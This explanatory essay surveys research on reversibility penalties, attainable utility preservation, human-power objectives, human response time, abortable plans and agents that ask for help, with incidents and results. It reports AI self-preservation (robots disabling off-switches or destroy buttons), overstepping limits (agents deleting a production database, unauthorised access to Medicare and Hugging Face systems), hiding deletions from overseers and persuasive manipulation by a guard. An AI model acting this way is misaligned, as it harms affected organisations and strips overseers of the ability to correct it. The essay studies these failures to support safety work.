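Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or one period later. Building now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, the government learns how much the valley was worth. With equal probability, the dam then brings a further gain of 40 or a loss of 30.

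| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Build now, permanently | 10 + 20 − 15 = 15 |
| Wait, then build whatever the news | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| Wait, then build only if the news is good | 20 |
| Build now, remove the dam for free if the news is bad | 10 + 20 = 30 |

Waiting and then using the news is worth 20, so building now is a mistake. A planner who forgets about the news makes this mistake by comparing only the first two rows. The difference of 15 between the second and third rows is the *quasi-option value*, the value of being able to act on what one learns. Building now gives up this value, which is the extra loss from making an irreversible choice.

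The last row shows that the problem with building now is that the dam would be permanent. If the government could remove it for less than 20, building now would be best.

The argument depends on useful information arriving in time. It also needs a figure for the possible damage, which a designer who can't list the dangers doesn't have. The measures below replace that figure with something an agent can estimate, such as whether it can return to its earlier state or how much else it could still do.

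### Learning what cannot be undone

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies, of the average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. With γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to be reached in 100 steps has a reachability of 0.37.

Alongside its task policy, an agent can learn a *reset policy*, trained to return everything to the starting state. *Leave No Trace*, a method from 2017, uses the reset policy to abort trials early. If an action would push the estimated reachability of the starting state below a threshold, the agent starts resetting instead of taking it. If the reset fails, the agent asks a person for help. For example, a robot inserting a peg would turn back as the peg approached the edge of the table, if its estimate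 was right.

An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can't take any irreversible action, even a useful one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent can't make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs.

*Reversibility-Aware Exploration* (2021) uses the order of events to identify changes that can't be undone. A network compares pairs of states and estimates whether a change from s to s′ is more likely than a change from s′ back to s. Glasses often break but never become whole again, so the network would classify breaking a glass as irreversible. But the order of events also depends on how the agent behaves. If a robot has only ever stacked boxes, the network could classify stacking as irreversible even though the robot is able to unstack them.

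PAINT, which Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, introduced, asks people which states are irreversible but needs few answers. Until somebody resets the environment, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, and every state before a reversible one is also reversible. The person can therefore find the turning point by binary search:

1. Label the middle state of the recording.
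2. If it is reversible, search the later half. Otherwise, search the earlier half.
3. Repeat until one step separates the last reversible state from the first irreversible one.

A recording of 500 steps takes about nine labels instead of 500.

PAINT trains a classifier on the labels, and the agent asks for a reset when the estimated chance that its state is reversible falls below 0.5. The person resets the environment and labels the new recording in the same visit. To discourage the agent from getting stuck, PAINT adds a permanent penalty for irreversible states, much like Thomas and colleagues' penalty for failure.

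In a simulated maze with trenches, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. For a simulated half-cheetah that could flip onto its back, about 8,700 labels replaced 3 million. In two tasks where a robot arm moved a mug or inserted a peg, PAINT also needed far fewer resets than Leave No Trace and Reversibility-Aware Exploration. It used 80 and 124 resets, roughly one per 25,000 steps.

The classifier was less accurate than these savings suggest. In the maze, it correctly labelled the route to the goal as reversible but labelled everywhere else irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. These errors helped the agent learn by leaving it less of the maze to explore, but they would make the classifier unreliable for judging what can be undone. Xie and colleagues also warn that if the agent first meets irreversible states late in training, the classifier may label them reversible,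 and the agent would then ask for help too late.

Their theorem bounds the loss from such errors too loosely to give much reassurance. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.99 and the classifier's estimate is never off by more than 0.01. The bound is then 200, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total.

PAINT also learns by getting stuck. In the maze, after detecting a trench, the agent moved at random to collect more examples of irreversible states, and it learned more slowly without this step. Getting stuck is acceptable when a person can put the agent back at the start, but this way of learning would not have helped PocketOS, whose production database an agent deleted in nine seconds.

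### Measuring how much else becomes impossible

A yes-or-no test of reversibility treats small and large losses alike. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a box that blocks an agent's way. Pushing the box down jams it in a corner permanently. Pushing it right takes a slightly longer route and leaves the box movable, but the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the exact starting position. A penalty of 1 − R for losing the starting state is 1 in both cases, so the agent takes the shorter route and jams the box.

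*Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = average over all states z, of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Here s is the present state and s′ is a *baseline*, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β is the weight of the penalty. Jamming the box makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, so it brings a larger penalty, and in the test the agent took the longer route.

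The measure still handles large losses oddly, because each further loss adds a smaller penalty. Suppose a room contains 100 vases and the agent can break any of them. Breaking the first vase makes half of all combinations of whole and broken vases unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second makes half of the remaining combinations unreachable and adds 0.25. The tenth adds about 0.001, so an agent that has broken nine vases has almost no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. This could correct the problem, but someone would have to decide which states matter.

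Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

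Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 2 if the agent does nothing and 10, 4 and 3 if it acts. The changes are 0, 4 and 1, so the penalty is λ × 5/20. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.17.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because an agent about to be switched off could do much more for almost any goal by preventing the shutdown. If only losses counted, doing so would incur no penalty.

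Turner and colleagues compared versions of the method on five small grids. In each, the agent had a task and could cause one side effect that was not part of its reward. The side effects were jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to break, and blocking a pallet that was on its way to a person. The table shows which agents got the best result.

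| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, only losses count | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
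| AUP, looking one step ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The vase and the pallet show why the baseline matters. If the penalty is measured against the starting state, the agent is penalized for any change, even one it did not cause, so it has a reason to stop the pallet. If the penalty is measured against a world in which the agent never acted, the rescued vase counts as a deviation because it would have broken. The agent collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt. The full version of AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step.

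The version in the last row of the table fails because it compares disabling the off-switch now with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 250. If it waits one step and then disables the switch, it can collect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though the switch would otherwise have shut the agent down. The full version corrects this by using a perfect model of the grid to simulate several steps of doing nothing.

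Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects on the crate grid, which supports Turner and colleagues' claim that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. But they expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also counted gains. The tests are therefore more informative about those two choices than about auxiliary goals.

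These studies used tiny grids and simulated robots. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in larger environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaced AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjusted the penalty's weight during use. This adjustment requires someone to recognise harmful outcomes after they happen.

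### Making human power the goal

AUP protects the agent's own ability to pursue goals, on the assumption that the same kinds of damage would reduce people's abilities too. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring people's abilities directly and having the agent increase them. The agent has no other task and doesn't try to guess what anyone wants. It needs a model of the world and a model of how people would pursue various goals, including the mistakes they would make.

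Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. It builds up the measure in four stages:

C = 1 if the person's goal is met, otherwise γ × the average of C at the next step

I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals

P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people

L = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of (the discounted sum of 2^(−ηP) over time)^ρ

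C is the chance that the person reaches a given goal, weighted so that later success counts for less. It is zero if the process ends before the person reaches the goal.

I is the person's power in bits. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If each choice leads to a coin toss between two outcomes, the person can reach any of four outcomes with probability ½. Their power is then log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits with ζ = 2, the value the researchers favour. Power therefore depends on how reliably a person can reach outcomes as well as how many they can reach.

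P combines everyone's power and gives the most weight to those who have the least. L extends this to the future, with penalties for uneven power over time and for uncertainty. The robot maximises L *softly*, usually but not always picking the action with the highest value. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, and pushing it to its maximum could damage those aspects.

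Under this measure, offering a person too many options lowers their power, because they pick the wrong one too often. Suppose a robot decides how many options to offer, each leading to a different outcome. In the researchers' model, the best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks the right option. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19.

The only experiment in the two papers uses a small grid with one robot and one person. A locked door separates the person from a green square they want to reach, and only the robot can fetch the key. The robot was not told about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without a task reward. The experiment is weak evidence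 about safety, because nothing on the grid could go permanently wrong and the robot had no off-switch to protect.

The theory also predicts that the robot will sometimes check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot asks once. It eventually obeys, because otherwise the person would not have had the choice.

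### When the robot protects itself

Heitzig and Potham name several drawbacks, the most serious being that the robot may disable its own switches. They analyse a robot that makes a person more powerful and can disable its pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, since its destruction would permanently take away the power it gives the person. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if it expects the person to use the button too often or if its help is worth too much.

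A simplified, single-step version shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a working pause button gives the person one extra bit of power, the robot's help is worth k bits, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. The robot then leaves the button working only if the chance of a pause is below 1/(2ᵏ − 1). That limit is one in seven if the robot's help multiplies the person's options by eight (3 bits), and about one in a thousand if it multiplies them by about a thousand (10 bits). So the more useful the robot is, the lower the chance of a pause must be for it to leave the button working. Yet an overseer who suspects that the robot's model is wrong needs the button most when the robot overestimates its usefulness.

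The protection for people with little power also has limits. With ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 experiment, the robot can't justify taking away one person's last choice by giving more power to one other person who started with the same amount, but it can by giving more to two others. If three people have two options each, the sum in the formula for P is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's choice and gives the others eight options each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so P rises. To rule out such trades against a million others with two options each, ξ would have to be about 20.

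Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance through research that only it can understand. They are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only where they increase its measure of human power. But that measure relies on the robot's own models, and they warn that flawed training could make those models convenient instead of accurate. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

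### Where keeping options open goes wrong

A reversible action can still do harm. A patient who spends a night in avoidable pain and recovers fully ends up in the same state as one who slept well, so reachability with γ = 1 shows no loss. Reachability can also miss some irreversible harms. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, every file on the company's system is still in place, so a model that covers only that system shows no change.

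Some necessary acts, such as surgery or legally required data deletion, are irreversible. A penalty can allow them where a strict rule would not, but only if its weight is right. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight, β, on each grid and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. Outside an experiment, nobody has such a score for dangers they failed to list. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. That is safer, although a weight that works for one task may be too light for the next.

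Doing nothing can also close options. In the dam example, waiting is worth 20 because the government can still build later. If its permit expires after the first period, waiting is worth nothing and building now is worth 15. AUP never penalises inaction, because it uses inaction as its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty when the baseline is a crash. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but defining such a default for every task brings back part of the problem of listing the dangers.

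An agent that values options may also interfere with other people's choices. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. Agents that used relative reachability or AUP's measure, with the starting state as the baseline, took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi can't be undone. The stepwise baseline prevents this, since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. The human-power objective has no such baseline. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they probably won't. Someone's ability to take a risky job or give away their savings would then depend on that prediction.

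A way back is also useful only while it is open, and only if it leads somewhere safe. With γ = 1, a route back that takes a year counts as much as one that takes a minute. Discounting favours the shorter route, but it doesn't subtract the time a person needs to notice the problem. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions doesn't help an overseer who is away for a week. If the restored system is not in a shelter and needs constant steering, somebody also has to be there to do it.

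## Leaving people enough time to correct an agent

A way out of danger is useful only if someone takes it in time. A person needs time to notice a sign of danger, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Drivers and pilots who are already paying attention can do this in seconds. Gill and colleagues allow one to two seconds for a driver, and the designers of the aircraft alert system TCAS allow five for a pilot. A driver who is reading while the car steers itself needs longer, because they first have to look up and take in the traffic. Software agents often run with nobody watching, so the response can take months.

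### Where the time went in two incidents

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the response using emails and text messages that the government later released.

| Step | Finished by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
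| OpenAI notices the access | 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Its staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | about 4 days |
| They decide to take the portal offline and do so | 15 September | less than a day |

The response took 88 days. It would still have taken about 87 if Services Australia had read the email at once, because most of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the access. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the access while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better.

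After the portal went offline, people were still working out what had happened. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but later that month the company said the agent had accessed them. Services Australia didn't need to know this before acting, because taking the portal offline was a sensible precaution either way. People can therefore start a corrective action sooner if it requires little understanding of what happened.

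In the July incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but it responded much later. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began investigating on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were dealing with the same incident. By then the attack had been over for a week.

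Checking every action in advance would also have been impractical. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions in the campaign that began on 9 July. A person spending ten seconds on each would have needed 49 hours without a break.

### When slow correction is good enough

Slow correction does little harm if nothing important can happen in the meantime. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano uses this idea to isolate part of the problem of making AI systems do what people want, known as the alignment problem. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes.

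His argument has four premises:

1. The decisions an AI makes before people can retrain it do little harm in total.
2. People can keep collecting data on what the AI does and retraining it.
3. The objective they use in training scores each decision correctly.
4. Training improves the AI's behaviour about as quickly as theory predicts for simpler models.

If all four hold, an AI may still behave badly whenever it meets something new, but retraining corrects it before the harm adds up. Designers then don't have to anticipate every difficult situation. They do need a good objective, which is the part of the problem Christiano wants to study.

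The formal version counts decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before people can retrain it on the latest data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved AI, within

O(ρk√T)

where O(…) leaves out a constant factor. To justify this, Christiano measures the cost of a decision as if the AI behaved well ever after. Suppose we start with a perfectly behaved AI and replace its decisions with the real ones, one at a time and in order. Each replacement adds the cost of one decision, so these costs add up to the total loss. A standard result about learning from a stream of data then limits their sum. Christiano works this out for k = 1 and expects longer delays to be similar.

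Since the loss can't exceed ρT in any case, the bound is informative only once T is larger than k², ignoring the constant. Suppose people retrain an AI once a day. If it makes 100 decisions a day, the bound becomes informative after 10,000 decisions, or 100 days. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day, this takes 100 million decisions, or 27 years. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a faster agent, even if people respond as quickly as before.

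The first premise doesn't hold for irreversible actions. An agent deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request, so ρ was roughly the value of the data. An undo window makes ρ much smaller if someone uses it in time. Limits on what an agent may do have a similar effect. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day and its overseer checks every three days, it can waste at most $1,500 between checks.

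The Medicare incident shows how the second premise can fail, since nobody can retrain an AI on behaviour they haven't noticed. The premise also fails if the AI can corrupt its own training or seize control of resources before people respond.

The third premise can fail even when there is plenty of time. Christiano points out that people may not learn for years whether a decision was good. He also describes a world in which any big change takes thousands of small steps, spread over thousands of days. Every decision in that world would be low-stakes, and people would have years to object. AI systems could still ruin that world if people didn't understand the steps well enough to know what to object to.

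The fourth premise is unproven for neural networks, because the standard result covers only simpler, "convex" training problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks and thinks the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with that. He doesn't claim that the world is low-stakes, and he treats handling catastrophes as the other part of the alignment problem.

### Plans that people can stop at any stage

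Switching an agent off may not stop what it has started. Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans*, a 2016 entry on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. Pressing a shutdown button stops the AI, but the nanomachines may carry on. A plan is *abortable* if people can easily switch it, at any time, to a course that has very little net effect on the world. To make its plan abortable, the AI would build the nanomachines so that an abort instruction makes them and all their copies destroy themselves.

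Abortability is narrower than the reversibility measures in the previous section because it concerns only the consequences of the agent's own plan. The completed part of the plan and the abort procedure should together have as little effect as possible.

The same distinction applies to ordinary software. Suppose an agent has to rename 10,000 files and someone switches it off after 4,000. Programs that expect either the old names or the new ones may then fail. In an abortable version, the agent records each old name before changing it and prepares a script that restores them all. If restoring a file takes a tenth of a second, aborting after 4,000 files takes nearly seven minutes, and those minutes count towards the response time.

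A late abort may also be less reliable. Suppose the nanomachines double in number every hour and each has a 0.01% chance of failing to respond to the abort instruction, independently of the others. If people abort the plan when there is one machine, the chance that it survives is 0.01%. Ten hours later there are 1,024 machines, and the chance is about 10% that at least one survives, which could be enough to start the growth again.

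Some steps, such as sending an email to a customer, have no abort procedure. An agent can postpone these steps until the rest of the work is ready and ask for approval just before them. This gives people the whole preparation period to stop the plan.

### Agents that ask before they act

When an agent asks for help, people don't have to notice the problem themselves, which was the slowest part of the response to the Medicare incident. Asking can also be the only safe way to learn which actions are dangerous. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every round, while the other leads to a *trap*, after which the agent earns nothing whatever it does. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can't find out on its own without risking the trap.

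In Kosoy's setting, the agent can either act or *delegate*, which means that an advisor acts in its place while it watches. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best long-term action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the likelier ones, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
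2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after every round and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

If γ is the discount factor, h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. Kosoy proves that the total loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than h^(3/4), and that the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). If h grows 10,000-fold, the bound on the loss grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations grows 10-fold. The bound on the loss per round therefore falls to a tenth, and the share of rounds in which the agent delegates falls to about a thousandth.

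The agent can end up performing better than its advisor, who only has to be safe and occasionally right. But both bounds grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 times as many hypotheses make the bounds at least 1,000 times looser. The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be among them.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not assume a finite list of possible environments. At each step the agent faces a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks a *mentor* what to do. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent never observes that chance. The paper measures the agent's success by its *regret*, which here means the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's.

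The agent can learn from the mentor because similar situations call for similar actions. Copying what the mentor would do in a situation at distance δ from the present one adds at most Lδ to the risk, where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.

The paper first proves that local generalization isn't enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct action out of two. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns the correct action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. In the paper's construction, each mistake carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who always picks the correct action would certainly survive.

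To avoid this, the mentor's behaviour has to follow a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The agent learns to predict the mentor by asking at random moments and giving less weight to policies that predicted wrongly, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks whenever it intends an action the mentor has never shown it in a similar situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

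With both methods, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as T grows, but very slowly if n is large. The table shows how the bounds scale for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Regret, T^(−1/(2n+1)) | Share of steps with a question, T^(−1/(4n+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
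| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

An agent that works with text and files would need very many numbers, unless a few of them capture everything that matters for safety. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where mistakes can be permanent and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. Some earlier guarantees instead cover only the agent's performance in the states it actually reaches, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as successful because no action could improve its situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per step and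 the rate of questions both go to zero. Their guarantee covers infinitely many possible states, which Kosoy's doesn't, but it ensures only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

### When the answer comes late

In all of these models, help arrives within the same step, so nothing changes while the person thinks. A real agent has to ask early enough that it can still avoid the danger when the answer arrives. Suppose the agent on the cliff grid moves at speed 4 and an answer takes three steps. If it holds its speed while waiting, it travels 12 cells and then needs at least 7 more to stop, so it has to ask at distance 19 or earlier. If it brakes while waiting, it can ask as late as distance 7, because it will stop one cell from the edge and can stay there until the answer arrives.

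In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until people answer, since they may be slow. This works only if waiting is safe. For example, a server that needs a restart every night will crash if the agent that restarts it pauses for a week.

An answer also takes longer to arrive if the person has many agents to help. Suppose each agent asks one question an hour at a random time, and the person takes 30 seconds on average to answer. With 100 agents, the person is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. An agent then gets its answer after three minutes on average, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes answer lengths vary randomly. With 110 agents the average is six minutes, and with 120 the queue grows without limit. According to the theorems, agents will ask less as they learn, but new agents ask most, so the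 delay is likely to be longest when the agents know least.

To ask for help early, an agent must also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar, and experiments described by Plaut show that this can be difficult. In the video game CoinRun, an agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take over for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked when the agent had no strongly preferred action. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent was more likely to get help the longer it took. Plaut notes that this worked only because running to the wall did no harm. If pursuing the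 wrong goal had been dangerous, help would often have come too late.

When nobody is available to answer, an agent can stop. Plaut and his collaborators gave 12 language models 144 simulated tool-use tasks, and another language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents when they must quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the helpfulness score by 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised the safety score by 0.17. The experiment doesn't show whether quitting itself made the difference, since a general reminder to be careful might have had the same effect.

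Stopping at every unfamiliar situation would prevent the agent from learning. Plaut describes a theoretical agent, developed with Liaw, that has no mentor but can always use a safe fallback that earns nothing. It tries its normal policy only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops using it where it has enough evidence that the policy does badly. The longer the agent is due to run, the wider the range of situations it may explore. Its average loss compared with the best policy goes to zero if similar situations give similar rewards and its actions don't affect which situations come up.

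### When the agent does not cooperate

A margin gives people more time to respond, but they may not be able to use it if the agent hides what it is doing. Suppose an agent deletes a database that people can restore for 48 hours, and also turns off the notification. If the overseer discovers the deletion on the third day, it is too late to restore the database. Automated guards can shorten the time it takes to notice, but only if the relevant actions are visible to them.

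Asking for help depends even more on the agent's cooperation. Plaut thinks a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, so he intends the approach for training agents, not for catching misaligned ones afterwards. The aim is to leave an agent uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask. An abort procedure also depends on cooperation, because the agent that carries out the plan has to build the procedure and leave it working.

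An agent that resists correction can also make the last safe moment come earlier. Heitzig and Potham's robot, for example, may disable its own off-switch if it expects people to use the switch too often. If people have no other way to stop the robot, they have to act before it disables the switch, even if the harm they want to prevent is still months away.

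## Forecasting harm in the actions of language-model agents

In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac proposed treating AI safety as a control problem. Developers usually train a model to produce outputs that people prefer, judging each output separately. Bajcsy and Fisac argued that this approach misses much of the danger, because the effect of an output depends on how people respond to it and on what the system does next. Under their proposal, designers would have to reason about the whole exchange, as control engineers do when they calculate which states of an aircraft lead to a crash.

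For an agent that works through text and tools, the state, dynamics and fallback policy all need replacements. A car's state is its position and speed, which sensors can measure. The state of an agent that does a company's bookkeeping includes bank balances, files and permissions, most of which the agent never sees. It sees only text, such as a web page or the output of a command. A guard has to judge the situation from that text, directly or through a summary such as "has read confidential data".

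Researchers have to estimate how a company's systems will respond to the agent's next command and what the agent will do after that, because nobody can write an equation for these dynamics. They let agents try actions in a simulator, count what happened in recorded runs, or ask a language model to predict what comes next.

Most guards for language models fall back on blocking the action. Blocking, like waiting for an overseer's answer, works only if nothing gets worse in the meantime, so it doesn't help an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle.

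### Learning when to step in and what to do instead

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a safety filter that works on text. The designer defines failure by outcomes rather than wording. For a shopping agent, the signed distance ℓ is the budget minus the total in the cart. For a driving agent, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the track.

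ReGuard is a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) with extra training. For each action *a* in situation *z*, it estimates Q(z, a), the smallest signed distance that will occur if the agent takes *a* and ReGuard then does its best to avoid failure. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard takes the action with the highest Q. The same estimate serves as both the alarm and the recovery policy, and the result is a least-restrictive filter.

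ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator, using the update

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where s′ is the state after the action and γ is 0.99. The second term is the reachability rule introduced earlier, with the usual discount to make learning converge.

A language model scores every possible next token, or piece of a word, and Pandya and colleagues use these scores as the Q-values. Trainers normally add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original wording, since it may otherwise produce gibberish. Here the penalty would have shifted the point where Q is zero, which separates safe actions from unsafe ones, so the researchers instead allow only tokens to which the original model gives a high probability.

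In the main test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles. Every half second, the guard reads a description of the car's surroundings and chooses between left, straight and right. The table shows what happened when each system drove the whole way.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
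| Same small model, trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard and the third system started from the same model, so the difference comes mainly from the training signal. ReGuard learned from actual collisions, while the third system learned from a language model's judgments of whether an action was safe, and the general-purpose models were poor at assessing safety.

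ReGuard rarely raised false alarms, flagging only 1% of the actions from which the best available driver could still have recovered. But it let through 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover.

To test how much the timing of the alarm matters, they also trained a second alarm to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. The recovery policy was good enough, but the alarm came too late for it to work, so the combination did not substantially improve on the unguarded agents.

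In the prompts, the obstacles have a radius of 10 m, and the car has a turning radius of 12 m and moves 5 m per decision. A car heading straight for the centre of an obstacle must start turning at least 8.4 m from the edge to avoid it. An alarm that looks one action ahead goes off only when the car is within 5 m of the obstacle, which is too late to avoid hitting it.

The second test used a simulated online shop. The agent could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and had to get the total under $50. In one run, the agent could do this only by removing the five most expensive items. Removing one cheap item made failure certain, but the failure wasn't visible until checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts. The small model without the extra training succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence that the extra training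 helped.

In the third test, the guard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. One version of this driver did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent. ReGuard learned to sound urgent, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. For a driver without this quirk, the share rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver and not whether it could foresee danger. ReGuard also had to intervene at 62% to 72% of steps.

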